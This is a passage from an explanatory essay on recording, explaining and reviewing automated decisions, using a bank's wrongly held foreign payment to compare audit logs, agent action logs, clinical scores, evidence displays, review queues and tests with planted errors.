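| Output | 0.80; model version |
| Explanation | Three attributions; method and baseline |
| Threshold and rule | 0.50 and the foreign-payment rule, each with its version |
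| Screen | Layout version, text in the order shown, panels opened |
| Time and workload | Opened 14:02:10, decided 14:02:27; 140 alerts waiting |
| Person and authority | Reviewer's role; free to release only if the rule allows it |
| Action | Declined; no override |
| Reviewer's reason | "No trip registered" |
| Result | This payment declined; card still active |
| What the result does not establish | That the customer did anything wrong |
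| What it depends on | The supplier having identified the phone correctly |
| What can be repeated | The score, while the vendor keeps this version; not the reviewer's judgement |
| Where to challenge it | Disputes team, with proof of the phone's identity |

The reviewer has to enter only his reason, and software can fill in the other fields without taking any of his time. The line stating what the result depends on is especially useful to this customer because it leads her to the supplier's mistake.

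A record can be formally complete and still lack the content needed to explain a decision. Brandes cut three sample records to the minimum their format allowed, and the standard format check accepted them with all the important answers blank. Real records have similar gaps. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons, one from each of 25 online platforms, in the public database set up under the EU's Digital Services Act. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked its grading. The statements that platforms send to their users may contain more than the database entries.

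### From the record to a sentence

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, work backwards from the explanations an organisation will have to give. A legal or business expert first lists them and writes a model sentence for each. An engineer then does the following:

1. works out which data the sentences need and designs a provenance trace, which links the decision to the data, activities, people and organisations behind it
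2. writes a query that follows the links back from a decision to the facts in a sentence
3. turns the sentence into a template with gaps for those facts and variants for different readers, such as "your credit score" for an applicant and "the borrower's credit score" for bank staff

When the system makes a decision, it only has to log the values. Other software builds the trace and the sentence if somebody asks. For the declined payment, that software could produce "We declined your payment because our data supplier did not recognise your phone and you had not registered a trip." Huynh and colleagues use templates instead of a language model because explanations required by law must not contain invented facts.

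However, a trace records what went into a decision, not how much each input mattered. A query for all the inputs would return both the large amount and the device, but the bank would have held the payment even for an ordinary amount. Huynh and colleagues suggest adding feature attributions to the trace, or simulating changed cases to produce counterfactuals.

The method was tried on two applications, designed with a credit reference agency and a local education authority. In one, a bank refuses someone a credit card after consulting the agency. In the other, the authority tells parents why their child did not get a place at their preferred school.

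| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Engineers' time | 29.6 days | 3.2 days |
| Time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit card figures include some of the work on the shared software, so the school figures are a better guide to how long a second project would take. Twelve sentences took about 24 hours. If each clear letter saved the authority a ten-minute call from a disappointed parent, 144 letters would save that much time.

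Doing this for a real decision system would take more hours than Huynh and colleagues estimated. They simulated both decision systems and left out the legal analysis and the work of connecting their software to a real one. They estimated the hours from the dates of the first and last changes to the files, and the engineers were three of the paper's authors.

The engineers revised earlier work 13 times, in some cases because the trace lacked a fact that a sentence needed. They were working in a simulation, so they could add the missing fact. A bank that discovers such a gap after a complaint can start recording the fact for future customers, but can't add it for the one who complained.

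### What a complete log leaves out

The record of the declined payment shows that the explanation was on the screen for 17 seconds, but not whether the reviewer read it. The log would be the same whether he checked the device, trusted the score or looked only for a registered trip.

A person asked three months later why he made a decision would probably reconstruct his reasons rather than recall them. Brandes notes that American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and are suspicious of reasons it supplies afterwards. A reason typed when the decision is made is therefore better evidence, though a person can type a respectable reason for a choice he made on instinct.

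A record can also be false. Brandes rewrote one sample record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and it passed every automatic check. Cryptographic seals show only that nobody changed an entry after writing it, so they would not have helped. A checker needs something the decision-maker did not write to detect a false entry, such as the vendor's own log of when the bank requested the score.

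### When software takes many steps

Some organisations now use AI agents, language models that look things up and take actions over many steps. Suppose an agent investigates held payments before the reviewer sees them. It searches the customer's messages to the bank for a mention of travel and gets an error. It searches again with her name misspelt, finds nothing and writes "no evidence of travel". If the log records only that a search took place, and not the search terms, nobody reading it later will find the misspelling.

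*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls for logs to include the exact request and result of each action, failed attempts, retries, human approvals, and which agent gave each task to which other agent. One missing field can make a question unanswerable. If a bank requires approval before an agent emails a customer, but the log has no field for approvals, a checker can't tell whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

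Nian and colleagues describe software that checks each action before it happens and stores a signed record. The software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which would delay an agent that takes 20 actions by about a sixth of a second. But it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless actions. At that rate, about one in five investigations of 20 actions would contain at least one false alarm, which might need a person's attention. The bank could avoid this by recording the actions without blocking any.

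A full log may also be too long to explain a decision by itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the best of three early methods found the step responsible for a failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer models may do better, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence behind an agent's result.

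If the logs are missing, investigators can sometimes work out from the text itself which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues report a method in which each agent leaves a hidden statistical pattern in what it writes. In groups of four to six agents, the method matched 82–87% of the text to the agent that wrote it, but it did far worse when the researchers removed all the agents' names. It has to be installed in advance, and it can't show whether the agents followed the rules.

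### The costs of keeping records

Storage is the smallest cost for a system like the bank's. If each alert's screenshot is 200 kilobytes, 12,000 alerts a day would fill less than a terabyte a year. Storing the text and the layout version instead would take much less space.

Privacy is a harder problem because every record is another copy of data about a customer's location, device and purchases. Under European data protection law, organisations should keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. But deleting data can prevent scrutiny. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British police force that deleted the images of people its face recognition system had not matched. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

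Records of decisions also document the work of staff. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. The respondents came from an online recruitment service, so the survey shows that these things happen but not how common they are.

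A checker needs to know the reviewer's time and workload to judge him fairly, so the bank can't avoid this risk by leaving them out of the record. It can restrict who sees them and why. British law does this for police logs of access to personal data. *What can we use logs for?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the only permitted purposes, such as checking that access was lawful and keeping personal information secure. Disciplinary and criminal proceedings are also permitted, so the restriction gives staff only limited protection.

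The same logs show that typed reasons can be slow to record and little used afterwards. The Data Protection Act 2018 required police to record a justification whenever they looked up or disclosed personal data. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) describes this as the hardest part of the log to automate and says that misconduct investigators rarely used it. According to PublicTechnology's *More standards for NHS and fewer requirements for police officers* (2024), the government argued that people who misuse data are unlikely to enter an honest reason, and that dropping the requirement could save up to 1.5 million police hours a year. Parliament has since removed it, and the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) confirms that the change is in force. Police systems must still log the date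 and time and, where possible, the officer's identity.

The government's argument is weaker for the bank's reviewers, who usually have no misconduct to hide and whose reasons a customer may want to dispute. But a reviewer with 18 seconds per alert will type whatever is quickest, such as "usual pattern", which may be clear to a colleague. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) describes the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, which found that files that looked poor to outsiders served the clinic's staff well enough.

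A checker can detect such stock phrases by comparing many records. Brandes found that the sample records supplied with the format gave the same instructions for challenging a disputed label as for challenging a decision to admit software. If the bank found "usual pattern" in the records of 400 declined payments, it would know that the phrase was nearly worthless as evidence, but not which payments the reviewer had a better reason to decline.

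## Which designs give useful reasons in the time available?

A reviewer with 18 seconds is more likely to give a good reason if he can check it in that time. An organisation can make that possible by simplifying the model, changing what the screen shows, or passing some cases to people with more time.

### A score the doctor can add up

Hospital doctors in England use a score called CURB65 to estimate how likely a patient with pneumonia is to die within 30 days. NICE's *Pneumonia in adults*, a guideline from the body that advises the health service, gives one point for each of five criteria. An invented 72-year-old man would score 3:

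| Criterion | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| New confusion | None | 0 |
| Blood urea over 7 mmol/litre | 9 | 1 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | 32 | 1 |
| Blood pressure under 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic | 118/70 | 0 |
| Aged 65 or over | 72 | 1 |

A score of 0 or 1 means a risk of death under 3%, a score of 2 means 3–15%, and a higher score means more than 15%. The table is a completely faithful explanation because it is the calculation. It also contains the counterfactuals. For example, if the doctor counts the man's breathing again and gets 28, his score drops to 2 and he moves to the middle risk group.

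Adding up the points takes seconds, but the urea result can take much longer to arrive. A shorter version, CRB65, leaves urea out. In *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients*, 2.4% of patients who scored 0 on CRB65 died in hospital, compared with 13.4% of those who scored 1 or 2. But leaving out urea can mean missing many more of the patients who die. *Validity of Pneumonia Severity Assessment Scores in Africa and South Asia* pooled several studies and found that a score of 3 or more on the version with urea identified about 70% of the patients who died, compared with 9% on the version without it. Both estimates are very uncertain.

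Saleem and colleagues point out that a doctor who can reconstruct a score can also recognise a patient it does not suit. At one cancer centre, 24 of the 165 patients with a "low-risk" score of 0 or 1 died within 28 days, according to *Predicting pneumonia mortality using CURB-65, PSI, and patient characteristics*. That is about 15%, roughly five times the highest risk the score assigns to that group. A doctor can see that none of the score's five items concerns cancer. In *Pneumonia* (2025), NICE still expects hospitals to use the score alongside clinical judgement for every adult they diagnose with pneumonia caught outside hospital.

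A bank could build a similar score for held payments, with an extra line for payments that combine a new device and a foreign merchant. It would probably catch less fraud than a model with 111 inputs. People may also fail to question a score even when they can recompute it. The optometrists who had the glaucoma scorecard followed 85% of the wrong advice.

### Evidence that is quicker to check than the task

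If the model has to stay complicated, the screen can show evidence for its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A completed sudoku is hard to produce but easy to check, and so was the line through the maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments. In eight of them, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of those eight. In the other three, a recommendation with a confidence score was also enough to achieve that result. None of the explanations in the remaining 21 experiments allowed checking. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results.

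Pointing to evidence usually saves time, but it does not always help people find errors. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a display for AI agents that look things up online, such as whether a family would save money with a museum membership. The display shows the web pages behind the answer, highlights the important parts, and lets people click around in the pages. Fourteen people had up to five minutes to check each answer. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with the display and 168 with only links and a list of the agent's steps. They corrected 68% of the wrong answers with the display and 61% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The display raised their confidence more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, and some people checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

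A simpler kind of highlighting caused harm in *HoT* (2025), where a language model marked the facts in a question and the places where its answer used them. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

| | Plain answer | Highlighted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 s | 47 s |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers spotted | 72% | 55% |

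Suppose 100 answers out of 1,000 are wrong. On these figures, people with highlights would reject 140 correct answers, compared with 191 without them, but accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28. They would make fewer mistakes overall but accept 60% more of the AI's errors, which might be acceptable for a search engine but not for a hospital.

One likely reason is that the same model made the mistake and chose the highlights, so it marked the facts it had used but not any it had overlooked. *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, had a milder version of this problem. It cut the average checking time from 73 seconds to 67, but saved little or no time when the answer was wrong.

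In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues gave 69 physicians an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray, sometimes with four confirmed examples of the same condition for comparison. Unlike the earlier chest X-ray experiment, this one also tested the diagnosis alone. When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with the examples and 64% without. When it was wrong, they were right 27% of the time either way. Physicians with no AI help did no better on those X-rays (24%), so the images were probably hard, and example images can't help someone who doesn't know what difference to look for.

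For fraud review, the best pointer therefore leads to evidence that the model did not produce and that could prove it wrong, such as the customer's own phone record. Grouping such evidence can save more time. *CST* (2026) sorts risky messages in long web discussions into groups and links each to its source. Reviewers using it needed at least 27% less time than with the comparison display and missed at most 5.3% of the risks.

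### A few reasons, or none until asked

Showing fewer reasons is the obvious way to save reading time. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) recommend that software for sorting patients in general practice show a short list of the main reasons for urgency and how uncertain it is, and require a deliberate override only in high-risk borderline cases. This advice is sensible, but none of the 22 AI triage studies in a review they cite had used real patients in routine general practice.

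The list on the online retailer's screen was already short, at six lines. When averaging decision times, Amarasinghe and colleagues included 600 seconds for each order an analyst escalated. Without that allowance, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 with LIME's six lines and 48 with TreeSHAP's. Even a short list therefore added about four to ten seconds, with no measurable benefit.

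The largest attributions are often a poor choice of reasons. In the held payment, the list includes the large amount, although it made no difference to the decision. A more useful design would show only facts that the reviewer can check and that would change the outcome. Reasons also have to vary between cases. In the retailer's first experiment, Jesus and colleagues found that analysts liked LIME least, probably because it gave much the same reasons from one order to the next.

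With more time, reviewers can use longer reasons. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. A language model writes a short summary of each alert with warning signs, reasons and references to the evidence. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They had at most about 300 alerts a month, which allows more than an hour for each. They said it helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, but nobody measured whether they made better decisions.

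A bank can also hide the explanation until the reviewer asks for it, or show it only when the model's confidence is low. If an explanation that takes four seconds to read appears on one alert in ten, it adds an average of 0.4 seconds per alert, and the bank's reviewers would be busy 86% of the time instead of 83%. But a reviewer who sees nothing wrong will not ask for an explanation, and a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

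In one experiment in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2024), feature attributions reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so if the bank showed attributions only when the model was uncertain, it would be showing them where they help least. In those cases, it would be better to give people a link to evidence or more time.

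### Facts without a recommendation

Software can also help people decide without recommending an answer. Zhang worked with airline pilots on diversions, when a flight has to land somewhere other than planned. If a program only names an airport at the end, the pilots have to work out whether it is right. Zhang favours software that helps throughout, for example by pointing out that the weather at one airport is getting worse, and recommends an airport only late in the process, if at all. The evidence for this comes mostly from qualitative studies with pilots.

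*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on security alerts. Its assistant selects which network data to show and gives the evidence for and against each type of attack, without choosing one. Thirteen people who were not security analysts took 142 seconds per alert with the assistant and 187 without, and their accuracy improved by 21%. The assistant worked best when it selected the data once, at the start. Singh and colleagues trained it on simulated analysts because they had no records of real ones, so it may select data less well for people with established habits.

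This design takes 142 seconds per alert, which is far too slow for the bank's main queue. It also fails if the software leaves out the one fact that matters, because the reviewer has no recommendation to disagree with and may not notice that anything is missing.

### Where the alert appears

The way a prediction reaches people partly determines how long they have to consider it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways hospitals have delivered predictions.

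A pop-up blocks the screen until someone responds. Staff at Duke ignored most of the pop-ups from their earlier system, but nurses in San Diego promptly acknowledged nearly all the alerts from a sepsis model called COMPOSER. Each nurse got an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. The death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points compared with the period before, though other changes at the hospital may have contributed. A nurse who gets an alert every two or three weeks can spend several minutes on it, regardless of how the hospital words the explanation.

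A score on a dashboard doesn't interrupt anyone, but it is easy to miss. A worklist ranks patients for staff to review when they have time, which suits pharmacists checking prescriptions better than doctors treating a cardiac arrest. A worklist is also little use if staff can't act on it. At Duke, staff could do something for only about a quarter of the patients whom a model flagged as likely to return to hospital after discharge.

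Some alerts open a ready-made set of tests and treatments. This saves time when the alert is right, but it also makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing. Other alerts call a team together. In one surgical intensive care unit, an alert let nurses page a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse. The average time to antibiotics was 1.6 hours, compared with 4.2 hours for earlier patients. The team can discuss the reasons at the bedside, but every false alarm takes up several people's time.

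### Slower queues, second readers and training

An organisation can keep most reviews short and send the hard cases to someone with more time. At the online retailer, analysts do this by escalating orders. They escalated 5.9% of orders when they had only the order data and 2.2% when they also saw the score. At 600 seconds per escalation, that difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds per order that the score saved, so most of the saving came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, so the experiment can't show how good the slower reviews were.

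Slow queues fill up quickly. If the bank hires one more reviewer and gives him ten minutes per payment, he can handle 36 payments in his six hours, or 0.3% of the day's alerts. If the other reviewers pass on 1%, the slow queue needs more than three people. The bank therefore has to restrict which payments go there, for example to those whose outcome depends on a single doubtful fact. Otherwise tired reviewers may use the slow queue to get rid of awkward cases.

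A second reader costs less per case but has to work independently. Suppose each reader catches 40% of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 4% of its correct outputs. If either can reject an output, together they catch 64% of the errors and wrongly reject about 8% of the correct outputs. But the second reader adds very little if the same misleading explanation persuades both. The second reader should not see the first reader's decision, and preferably not the explanation either.

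Training can replace explanations of things that are the same in every case. Reviewers can learn once what "new device" means, which baseline the attributions use and where the model tends to fail. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) argues that experts need this kind of training, and continued contact with the developers, before explanations on a screen can help them. Training ten reviewers for an hour takes 36,000 seconds of their time. If it lets the bank remove a line that takes two seconds to read, the reviewers save that much time in a day and a half. They still need explanations of facts specific to a case, such as that a "new device" is an old phone.

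### Testing with planted errors

An organisation needs cases with known answers to find out whether its explanations work. The bank could take old payments that it knows were genuine, mark the customer's familiar phone as new, and run them through the model. Some would then score above the threshold, and the software would explain those scores as usual. The bank could mix these flagged payments into the live queue, as long as the reviewers' decisions on them didn't affect any customer.

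It would then show half of all alerts with the recommendation alone and half with the explanation as well, chosen at random. In this invented result, the software is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000:

| Per 1,000 alerts | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 38 of 950 (4%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
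| Total overrides | 58 | 115 |
| Average time | 15 s | 19 s |

With the explanation, reviewers caught no more errors, rejected 57 more correct outputs and took over an hour longer. Their overrides doubled, so a manager who counted only overrides might conclude that the explanation had made reviewers think for themselves.

The bank would need roughly 385 planted errors in each half of the test to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught. If it planted one error in every 200 alerts, the test would take about 13 days, with about 15 minutes of reviewing each day.

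Planting more errors would be quicker, but reviewers who meet errors constantly behave differently. In the retailer's first experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent, and explanations appeared to make analysts more accurate than the score alone did. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the real fraud rate of 15%, and the benefit disappeared, though they had also made other changes, such as allowing escalation. Half of the answers in the *HANSEL* and *HoT* tests were wrong, so people may be even less alert in ordinary use.

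The retailer's experiment also included sham explanations. Some listed inputs at random, and others listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts took 56 and 62 seconds with these, including the allowance for escalation, and 58 to 67 with the real ones. Their decisions cost the retailer about the same with sham explanations as with real ones. The time analysts spend with an explanation therefore doesn't prove that it is useful. However, the sham explanations came last, when analysts may have learned to ignore the part of the screen that showed them.

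The analysts were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but they decided no better with LIME, so asking them whether it helped would have given the wrong answer. The share of errors caught is also an imperfect measure, as Zhang notes, because a reviewer can reject a wrong output by luck. Zhang also found that overreliance grows as people get used to a system, so the bank should repeat the test after a few months.

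### When to remove the explanation or the reviewer

If the explanation performs as badly as it does in the table, the bank should take it off the reviewers' screen. It can still store the attributions for the customer and the checker.

The same figures can show whether the reviewer is worth keeping. If a missed error costs £100 and a wrong rejection £5, as before, then reviewing 1,000 alerts without the explanation saves £2,000 by catching errors and loses £190 through wrong rejections. Wages add about £125, so the review is clearly worthwhile. But if reviewers caught only two of the 50 errors, they would save £200 and cost £315 in wrong rejections and wages, and the bank would do better to let the software decide. Fok asks the same question about systems that far outperform people. If explanations only make people trust such a system blindly, it is naive to call their approval oversight.

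*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) separates the ability to rank payments by risk from the authority to act on them. Its method lets software approve or block payments only where recent audited cases show a low enough risk of error, and it may not let software do either. This is better than removing all reviewers because of one average, since reviewers may be useless for small domestic payments but valuable for foreign ones.

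The need for recent cases is also a reason to keep some reviewers. If software blocks a payment and the customer doesn't complain, the bank may never learn that the payment was genuine. Conditions can also change quickly. During the Covid pandemic, according to Amusa and colleagues, sepsis alerts at one hospital system rose by 43%, and the system temporarily switched the model off. Reviewers can also know things the model doesn't, as Allegheny's call screeners did, and removing them may bring the decision under stricter legal rules. A bank should want stronger evidence before removing reviewers than before removing explanations, because an explanation is easy to put back on a screen, while dismissing reviewers loses people who know what fraud looks like.

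### The held payment in 18 seconds and in ten minutes

The held payment scored 0.80 because the data supplier had mistaken the customer's phone for a new one after she reinstalled the bank's app. Both of these designs give the reviewer a chance to notice:

| | 18 seconds | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's work during the wait | Rescores the payment with each input changed, looks up the phone | The same, and collects device history, past purchases and messages |
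| First thing on screen | Payment, trip status and one line of explanation | Evidence for and against fraud, without the score |
| What the reviewer can check | The phone's record, in one click | The supplier's log, the linked sources, the customer's own account |
| When the score appears | At the start | After he has noted his own view |
| Choices | Release, decline or pass on | Release, decline or keep on hold |

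When a reviewer has 18 seconds, the line might read "Phone marked new; app reinstalled today. Familiar phone would score 0.30." The reviewer can then check a fact and see why it matters. The three attributions go into the record. The line takes about three seconds to read, which is all the time the team has to spare, so the software should show it only when a single checkable fact would release the payment.

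The reviewer still can't tell in 18 seconds whether the payment is fraudulent, because a thief who had taken over the account would also have installed the app that day. The line can only help him see that the payment needs a longer look. The bank's rule on foreign payments requires him to decline it, so the bank would have to change the rule to let him pass it on for further review.

The reviewer with ten minutes can change the inputs to see what would release the payment. He can also compare the phone with the one the customer registered and call her on a number the bank already had.

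He should ask her about more than the phone. In their simulation of Pix, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts would stop 85% of payments made by thieves who have taken over an account, but only 55% of those that a swindler has talked the customer into making. If a swindler has talked her into this payment, the phone is still hers, and correcting the supplier's mistake would release the money to the swindler. If she says that she reinstalled the app herself and is buying a camera on holiday, he can release the payment and type "customer confirmed phone and purchase", but if she says that someone from the bank told her to reinstall it, he should keep the payment on hold.
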